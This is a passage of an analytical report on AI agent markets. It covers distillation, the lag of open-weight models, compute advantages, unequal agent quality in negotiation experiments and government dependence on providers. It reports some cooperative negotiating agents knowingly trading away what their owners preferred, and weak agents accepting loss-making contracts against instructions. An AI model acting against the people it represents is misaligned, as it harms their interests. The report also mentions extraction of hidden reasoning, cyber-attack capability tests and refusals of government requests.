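The fourth premise is the easiest to test, because rivals have openly used several substitutes for the leaders' data. The best known is distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, discards those that fail a check and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The training rule is the same as in pretraining, but the teacher's answers replace web pages. For agents, the most useful outputs are complete records of a task, including the reasoning and every tool call.

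Distillation is cheap compared with building tasks. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 50 billion tokens, which would cost $2 million at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, plus the price of the prompts. A shared set of 10,000 professional tasks can cost ten times as much before any training begins.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, but these terms are hard to enforce against a foreign company that uses other people's accounts. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation, using millions of exchanges with American models. A provider can defend itself by hiding the model's full reasoning, limiting how many requests an account can send and closing suspicious accounts. However, Lambert's August 2026 Interconnects article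 *GLM-5.3* describes recent research that extracted frontier models' hidden reasoning with simple methods. Lambert finds it odd that American companies have asked the government for help before fixing this weakness themselves.

Commentators disagree about how much distillation contributes. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls K3 "somewhat distilled". Lambert does not consider distillation the major factor in Chinese developers' progress, and the best example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Interconnects reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. A distilled model can imitate a stronger model's answers, but it does not receive the environments and graders it would need to keep learning by trial and error. Zhipu has an interest in crediting its own work, and some of its training data may still have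 come from stronger models. Even so, better post-training alone took an existing base model close to the public frontier in coding.

Followers can also buy environments. According to *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), a few leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments and datasets, and followers buy the same material later at a steep discount. In the model above, this market raises *d*. Exclusive contracts and the proposed ban on sales to China would lower *d*.

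The substitutes work less well for some skills than for others. Code is plentiful on public websites, but material for law, accounting or healthcare is mostly private, and Lambert expects open models to have more trouble keeping up in those fields. Kimi K3 did much worse at attacking computer systems than at writing web pages, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could have this effect because the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy.

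### Cursor's choice of base model

Cursor is a useful test because it had plenty of feedback from programmers but no large model of its own. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but generated 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the newer model, many of them harder. About 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went to additional training and reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If that total includes Moonshot's original training run, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute to improve the base model as Moonshot used to build it.

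The result was close to the frontier in coding. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's own harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67, each in its maker's harness at a high effort setting. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7. A company without its own frontier model could therefore sell an agent nearly as good as the best for about a tenth of the price, at least in coding.

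Cursor nevertheless decided that an open base was not enough. In *Composer 2.5*, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times as much total compute. SpaceXAI is supplying Colossus 2, a data centre with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips. In April 2026, SpaceX had obtained the right to either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work. When the two companies introduced the Grok 4.5 model together in July, Peers's *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* described Cursor as a soon-to-be subsidiary.

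Composer 2.5 is good evidence against the fourth premise in coding. Moonshot's open weights, which anyone could have downloaded, were an adequate starting point for an independent company to get close to the frontier. The deal with SpaceX supports the premise, because Cursor had better feedback than most companies and still wanted a partner with far more compute. The deal ended Cursor's independence and gave a large provider access to one of the best sources of programmers' feedback outside Anthropic and OpenAI.

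### How far behind open models are

The *capability lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a more accessible model reaching it. Three organisations have published detailed measurements. Epoch AI updated its work on the lag of open-weight models in October 2025 and has since added newer results, including two for particular skills listed in its *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models against American ones, and published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026) and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

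| Published | Measured by | Models and skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since 2023, overall | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2026, overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
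| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's overall figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For the October 2025 figure, Epoch plotted the scores of the best open and closed models over time and measured the average horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the open models' lag. The estimate came to 3.5 months, and Epoch was 90% confident that the true average lay between 1.1 and 5.3. The lag varied a lot. In 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

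For the May 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the year and looked for the most recent day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, up from 7 points in the earlier estimate. This increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it is well within the margin of error and the two methods differ slightly.

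CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the test results. The method assumes that a model is more likely to answer correctly the more its ability exceeds the question's difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

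Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new era, and find that the time halves from one era to the next. After OpenAI's o1 introduced models that reason at length, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up in 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era, in 4.8 months. But the halving depends on the choice of model. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. The first model of an era is also an easier target than the current frontier. When Moonshot released K2.6, Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7 had been out for four days.

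### Kimi K3 and later models

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 led some commentators to conclude that the lag had gone. Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was over. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz disagreed and put K3 at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

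K3's results were very uneven. When human voters compared web-page code, K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means voters prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, K3 got about 39% of the problems right, while some American models got close to 90%.

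The gap was also large in cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In the other, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

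Models released since then show a similar pattern. In August, GLM-5.3, with about a quarter of K3's parameters, beat K3 on many tests and Fable 5 on some, but was still half a year behind in cyber skills. In Amazon's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly outscored Fable 5.2 on a public software test, but every open model was far behind on Amazon's private test of very long tasks.

### Why the figures differ

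Much of the variation in estimates of how far open models trail closed ones comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the underlying skill. In the spring of 2026, independent researchers measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models on 17 benchmarks. For example, o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was about 4 to 6 months on public tests and about 8 to 10 months on private ones.

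CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. The model scored 90% on a public test of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On CAISI's private test, where models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, and a faulty setup at those companies can lower the scores.

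The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher index score, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

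CAISI's eight-month estimate is for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the agency considered the best Chinese model it had tested. Two months later, its estimate for GLM-5.2 was only six months. Part of the difference between CAISI's and Epoch's figures may therefore be due to which open model was newest at the time.

Lags also vary with the length of the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI considers the second figure less certain because it comes from fewer tests, but it suggests that the lag is longer for agents than for models answering single questions.

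Finally, the measured lag depends on when it is measured, because progress comes in jumps. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills for most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for open models. But GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. A lag measured this way covers only levels that open models have already reached, so it can look short just after the frontier has moved. Epoch's longer figure for October probably means that open models had still not matched the April advance.

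Together, the measurements support a lag of roughly four to eight months behind the best released models, with longer lags on private tests and long tasks. The compounding argument predicts that the lag would grow, but it has not clearly done so since 2025. However, even if the lag stays the same in months, the difference in ability can grow if the best models are improving faster than before. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3, which was fewer months behind than its predecessors at a time when more progress happened each month.

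### Models that providers keep to themselves

All these figures compare released models. A leading company may have a much stronger one that outsiders cannot test. If an open model matches a closed model released *L* months ago, and the developer had the closed model internally for *H* months before that, the open model reached this level of capability about *L* + *H* months after the developer did.

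Developers can wait months to release a model after training it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4. They also count 114 days, or nearly four months, from the assumed end of training for Anthropic's Mythos to the release of Fable 5. Adding four months to a lag of four to eight months gives a lag of eight to twelve months. Chinese developers seem to wait much less. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that American companies take months, whereas he thinks Zhipu releases its models within days of finishing them. He thinks this is probably the largest single reason why Chinese companies stay close to the public frontier. If he is right, part of their apparent catching up comes from releasing models sooner.

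The most striking evidence of an internal lead came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, and those three had a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them with little human guidance.

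No open model had done anything comparable, and K3 had failed most of the hardest FrontierMath problems three months earlier. The manuscripts do not show how many months long the internal lead is, because OpenAI did not run released models on the same problems with the same amount of compute. Open models were also already unusually far behind in mathematics, so the internal lead in everyday office work could be smaller.

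Unreleased models also strengthen the compounding argument. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next generation. This loop does not depend on users' feedback or their choice of product. Rivals also lose distillation as a substitute, because they cannot query an unreleased model. In the equation, the leader's gain from its gap rises and *d* falls.

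This loop also has limits. Further progress may become harder as fast as the tools improve, and then the leader would not pull away. Methods also spread when staff change jobs or competitors work out what a company has done. Cloutier and colleagues argue that this has happened in every era so far. But most of the catching up they describe followed the release of a product that others could study. If companies begin to keep their best models for internal use, past rates of catching up will be a poor guide to future ones.

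### Compute and capital

The leading companies also have more computing power and more money than their rivals, and these advantages, rather than feedback, may explain most of their lead. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fourfold each year over the 15 years to 2024, and that spending on it roughly tripled each year. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it or training costs will grow faster.

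xAI's early history supports this explanation. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three in the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used. xAI had data from the social network X, but it had no established base of AI users to learn from. They conclude that a newcomer willing to spend enough could still reach the frontier. Cursor's deal with SpaceX fits the same pattern from the other side, since Cursor had the users and went looking for compute.

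Compute cannot be the whole explanation either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶, 86 times as many. Yet K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147.4. GPT-5 scored 150.0 with about 11 times K2.5's compute. Epoch labels its estimates for the two American models as speculative, but they are unlikely to be wrong by enough to remove the difference in compute. K2.5 came out about half a year after both models, and by then a much smaller training run was enough to reach nearly the same level.

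Large budgets therefore seem to give a company a temporary lead more than a permanent one. The company that spends most reaches a new level of capability first, and others follow some months later using better methods, purchased training environments and sometimes the leader's own outputs. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep increasing its spending or find something new. Chinese developers have followed despite American limits on chip exports, although Axios notes that smuggled Nvidia chips have made those limits less effective.

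A provider's advantage can also compound through revenue. A better agent brings in more money, which pays for the compute and exclusive data that make the next agent better. The equation is the same, with *a* now standing for the improvement that each extra customer's payments can buy. This loop looks stronger than the feedback loop. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of its coding agent in May 2025, and no company has reported a comparable gain from training on its users' reactions.

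Rivals can make up for a lack of revenue by raising money from investors who expect them to be profitable later. Investors could stop funding them if those profits don't appear, which is how many platform markets ended up with one or two survivors. The leaders' income is also at risk. Lambert argues that if open models become good enough at coding, much of the leaders' income from business customers may come to depend on customer relationships, habit and better products, unless they find new tasks at which their models are clearly ahead.

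## When a weaker agent is good enough

The best open models trail the public frontier by several months, and a person on a free plan may be using something weaker still. How much this matters depends on the task. An old model that fills in a tax form correctly is as useful for that job as a new one, but it may get its user a worse price when it bargains against a new one.

### Availability, quality and quantity

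People's access to agents can differ in three ways, which Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, call availability, quality and quantity.

*Availability* is whether a person can use an agent at all. Someone has to offer it legally where the person lives, at a price they can afford and in a language they know. *Quality* covers the intelligence of the underlying model and the agent's speed, reliability, tools and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. *Quantity* is the number of agents a person can run at once.

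Suppose two homeowners need the same roof repair and use the same agent. One has a plan that runs a single agent, which gets one quote. The other can run nine at once, each getting a quote from a different roofer. If quotes are spread evenly between $8,000 and $12,000, the lowest of *n* quotes averages 8,000 + 4,000 ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars. The first homeowner can expect to pay $10,000 and the second $8,400, although their agents are equally available and equally good. Ten more agents would save the second homeowner only another $200.

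Using more agents can partly make up for using weaker ones. Sharp and colleagues cite research suggesting that several limited agents can outperform one advanced agent, especially if they use different models or tools. Near-identical agents tend to produce the same answers, so adding more of them soon stops helping.

When an agent fails, it may also hurt some users more than others. Someone with an accountant will probably catch a mistake on a tax return that someone with nobody else to ask may file. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely on agents most, so faults would hurt them most.

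### Fixed standards and positional tasks

A task has a *fixed standard* if success means meeting a requirement that doesn't depend on which agents other people use. An application for housing benefit has a fixed standard, because the claimant gets the right amount if the form is correct. In a *positional task*, such as bargaining or a lawsuit, the result depends on how your agent compares with the other side's. The test is whether your result would get worse if everyone else's agent improved and yours stayed the same.

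Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, use a formula that captures the positional case. They had 13 models negotiate with one another and gave each model a skill score, θ. Leaving out their adjustments for who speaks first and who plays which role, the first side's expected share of the gains from a deal is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

The gains are whatever the two sides get beyond what they would get by walking away. Equally skilled agents split them 50–50, and an agent one point ahead in skill takes 73%. The shares depend only on the difference in skill, so they do not change if both sides upgrade by the same amount.

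Fixed standards can still be demanding. If a form has 20 entries and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 82% of its forms (0.99²⁰) will be free of errors. At 99.9% per entry, the figure rises to 98%, which leaves very little for a stronger agent to add.

Many useful tasks are of this kind. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents run for the public good could fill in forms and look for unclaimed benefits, which would help low-income households most because paperwork burdens them most. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that agents could give ordinary people the help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Some of that help, such as disputing an unfair charge, becomes positional if the company's agent answers the complaint.

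A job application is harder to classify, because applicants fill in a fixed form but compete with each other for places. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a job with five interview places. If 20 of them have an agent that makes them twice as likely as the others to get an interview, each of the 20 has an 8.3% chance and each of the other 80 has a 4.2% chance. If all 100 have the agent, everyone's chance is 5%, the same as if nobody had it.

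The application therefore has a fixed part and a positional part. A basic agent can keep a good candidate from being rejected for a trivial reason by supplying a missing date or the right file type. An agent that writes a more persuasive letter mostly takes interviews from other applicants. Widespread use may even leave applicants worse off. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cause congestion by making searching and contracting easier, and an employer that receives ten times as many applications will read each one less carefully. In a lawsuit, filing the right document by the deadline has a fixed standard, while answering the other side's arguments is positional.

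A fixed-standard task can also become positional when someone has a reason to make it harder. In a price comparison, one offer is the cheapest, but sellers can design complicated prices with AI buyers in mind. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which simulated a market with one AI buyer and two such sellers, found that the set of offers used to test the buyer can matter as much as its overall score. A good result on ordinary price lists may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform once sellers have adapted to it.

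### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much people lose when a weaker agent trades their real possessions. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices, and the style their agent should use. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

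Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the markets differed. They exchanged goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

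| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. The two price differences are 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

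People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus and 4.06 to deals made by Haiku. These averages could hide unfairness, because deals that are unfair to the buyer and deals that are unfair to the seller can cancel out. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, but this sample is too small to reliably detect a modest preference for Opus. Still, a person who sells a bike for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65, so complaints are unlikely to reveal such gaps in a real market.

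Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

The experiment lasted one week and involved small sums, with volunteers at one company trading with colleagues. Both models came from the same provider. The price estimates use only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising trades. Because everyone had an agent, the results do not show whether a person with Haiku would have done better or worse by haggling in person.

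In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. Instructions had some effect this time. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books that the employees they represented wanted less, so that everyone would get one.

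The main problem in Project Swap was that agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a market like this, a longer conversation might help a person more than a better model would.

### Other tests of unequal agents

An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found similar disadvantages with models that are now several generations old. Agents negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. Against DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen2.5 model paid 1–2% more as buyers and received 7–14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself. Qwen2.5-7B also exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, and several models paid more than the list price after telling the seller how much they could spend.

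*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the closest test of Project Deal's result outside Anthropic. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which made $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 also did better as a buyer, so the stronger of two models from the same provider did better in both roles, as in Project Deal.

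When models from different providers bargained, the stronger one did not always do better. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains on average when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Sharp and colleagues count disposition as part of a model's quality, and here it seems to have mattered as much as intelligence. A model's rank on a general index is therefore a poor guide to how well it will bargain.

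The loss from delay mattered more than either. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose per round. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, changing these figures moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 17 for swapping which model sold. This is compatible with the weak effect of aggressive instructions in Project Deal. Telling an agent to bargain hard may change only its tone, whereas an agent that loses little by waiting has a reason to hold out.

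Some of the weaker agents' disadvantage seems easy to remove. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents can work out what the other side wants but often fail to profit from it, and that opening offers largely determine the final deal. In Project Deal, for example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. A harness that looked up recent prices before making the first offer might have closed much of that gap.

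*PieArena* gives more direct evidence that a better harness helps weak models most. Its harness tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. In a negotiation over a job offer between two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the harness raised the joint gains from 75% to 86% of the maximum, compared with 87% for pairs of business students. When different models negotiated several issues at once, the harness moved Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from 12th place to 7th, while the strongest models gained little.

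### Enough for everyone, or no large gaps

Access to agents could be fair in two senses. Under the first, *enough for everyone*, each person's agent must reach a set level, and it does not matter how far other agents exceed it. Under the second, *no large gaps*, the differences between people's agents must stay small.

For fixed-standard tasks, the goal should be to give everyone an agent that is good enough. If two people both receive the housing benefit they are owed, neither is worse off because the other had a better agent. Narrowing the gap between their agents would achieve nothing, and holding back the better one could do harm.

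For positional tasks, guaranteeing a minimum level of capability is not enough. A tenant's agent may know the law, read the lease correctly and write well, and still get a poor deal because the landlord's agent is better. The tenant needs a smaller gap between the two agents' abilities.

A minimum level of capability still helps in bargaining, because agents above it rarely accept a loss. In the weakest of Liang and Xu's three groups of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended with one side accepting a contract that would lose it money, although its instructions forbade this. The rate was 0.6% in the middle group and zero in the strongest. Nearly all the loss-making contracts involved two older models that do not reason step by step. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that calculates the profit before an agent can accept a contract. This would protect the user of a weak agent from a loss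 but would not get them an equal share of the profit.

On its own, the no-large-gaps standard would allow a market in which everyone has an equally bad agent. That might sometimes be acceptable. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated markets made up entirely of the smallest model tested were the most efficient, though the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of size. Liang and Xu found the opposite in one-to-one bargaining, where pairs of top models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and pairs of the weakest 91.0%. Equal but weak agents can leave both sides poorer, so positional tasks call for a minimum level of capability as well as a limit on the gap.

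How large a gap is acceptable depends on what is at stake. Losing $2.68 on a household item hardly matters. If a weaker agent cost a tenant the same 12% it cost buyers in Project Deal, the loss on a rent of $2,000 a month would be $2,880 a year. At the 2% that weak buyers lost in the 2025 study, it would be $480. Nobody has measured the loss for rents, and it would be zero if the landlord refused to negotiate.

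### Universal basic agency

The strongest version of the enough-for-everyone standard treats an agent as something the state owes its citizens. Sharp and colleagues describe this idea, called *universal basic agency*, as a promising one to study. It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must distribute *primary goods* fairly. These are things that people need whatever else they want from life, such as basic rights, opportunities and income. The argument runs as follows:

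1. People are entitled to a fair share of primary goods.
2. Primary goods are useful for almost any plan of life.
3. Capable agents are useful in this way, because they can do paperwork, find opportunities and deal with institutions for people with very different aims.
4. People are therefore entitled to an agent good enough to be of real use to them, even if others have better ones.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Cars and telephones are also useful for many purposes, but few people would call them primary goods. A person with a fair income could also buy an agent. The argument is stronger if public offices, banks and employers start to design their services around agents. A person without one would then lose access to things that are clearly primary goods, much as a person without a bank account already struggles to rent a home. For this reason, Sharp and colleagues put most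 weight on universal availability where agents become a gateway to services and opportunities.

A common reply is that societies already accept unequal access to experts. A rich defendant can hire a better lawyer than a poor one, and few people want the government to stop this. If this is tolerable, it seems tolerable for some people to have weaker agents than others. Sharp and colleagues raise the comparison but leave open whether agents require a stricter standard.

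There are good reasons to think unequal access to AI agents is harder to justify than unequal access to lawyers. A lawyer has limited hours, so even a very rich client can pursue only so many disputes at once, whereas a company could use thousands of copies of an agent to contest every customer's refund. Societies also tolerate unequal legal help largely because giving everybody an excellent lawyer would be ruinously expensive, which might not be true of giving everybody a competent agent. Even that tolerance has limits, since many countries pay for a lawyer when a poor defendant faces prison.

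Most people with a small dispute have no lawyer, so a mediocre agent would improve their position even if the other side had a better one. The main effect of cheap agents could be to reduce the long-standing inequality between people who have lawyers and people who don't.

Universal basic agency still leaves most of the problem with positional tasks unsolved, because it guarantees only a minimum. Rawls asked for more than a minimum in one positional setting, politics. He held that political liberties must be worth roughly the same to rich and poor citizens, so that wealth does not decide who can influence elections. On that view, a basic agent for everyone would not be enough if wealthy groups could run thousands of better ones in a political campaign.

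### How a fixed floor loses value

Suppose a government guarantees everyone an agent of some minimum quality, whether it runs the agent itself or pays for a private one. At the start, the best public agent is 0.5 points ahead of the guaranteed one on *PieArena*'s skill scale, and it improves by 0.1 points a month, a rate invented for illustration. The table compares a fixed minimum with one that stays five months behind the frontier.

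| Months since the guarantee began | Share of gains in bargaining, fixed floor | Share of gains in bargaining, moving floor | Correct benefits forms, fixed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 38% | 95% |
| 12 | 15% | 38% | 95% |
| 24 | 5% | 38% | 95% |

After two years, the basic agent is as capable as it was at the start and fills in forms just as well, but it has lost most of its value in bargaining. In practice, the decline would probably be less steep, because a weak agent's owner can walk away from a bad offer, and all nine of Liang and Xu's models drifted towards an even split when theory predicted a lopsided one.

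Even fixed standards can change. A benefits office may redesign its website or add checks against fraudulent claims written by AI, and an agent that used to succeed will start to fail. A guarantee should therefore specify results instead of naming a model. For a benefits form, it could require that 98% of test applications have no errors, in every language the office supports, with a new test whenever the form changes. For bargaining, it could limit how much worse the basic agent does against the strongest public agent than against a copy of itself, tested as both buyer and seller. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring such gaps between free and premium agents.

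A government could maintain a moving floor without building a frontier model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so the main work would be replacing the basic agent regularly and keeping its harness up to date. But public tests can include only agents that outsiders can use, so they will understate the gap if a company negotiates with its customers through a stronger, unreleased model.

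## Government and military dependence on private providers

Most governments that use AI agents rely on models that private companies built. Three questions help to establish how dependent a government is on a provider:

1. **Refusal.** Can the provider refuse a use that the government considers lawful?
2. **Withdrawal.** Can the provider, or the government of its home country, cut off the service?
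3. **Replacement.** How long would it take to get a substitute working equally well?

The answers depend heavily on where the model runs.

| | Hosted model | Licensed model on the government's own computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Through contract terms, the model's training, or blocking requests | Through contract terms and training | Through the licence and training, but the user can retrain the model |
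| Withdrawal | At once | The provider can end the licence and stop supplying new versions, but may be unable to switch off the old one | Impossible for copies the user has; possible for future versions |
| Replacement | Urgent, because work stops when the service does | Usually months, including security tests | At the government's own pace |

A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even when its provider isn't involved. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it declined some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed Anthropic's help to resolve this. With an open-weight model, the agency could have hired someone else to retrain the model.

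### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The US military used Claude under the second arrangement. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

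In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining limits but kept those two. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Michael complained about a meeting on December 4 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

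Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and excluding it from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

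Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months.

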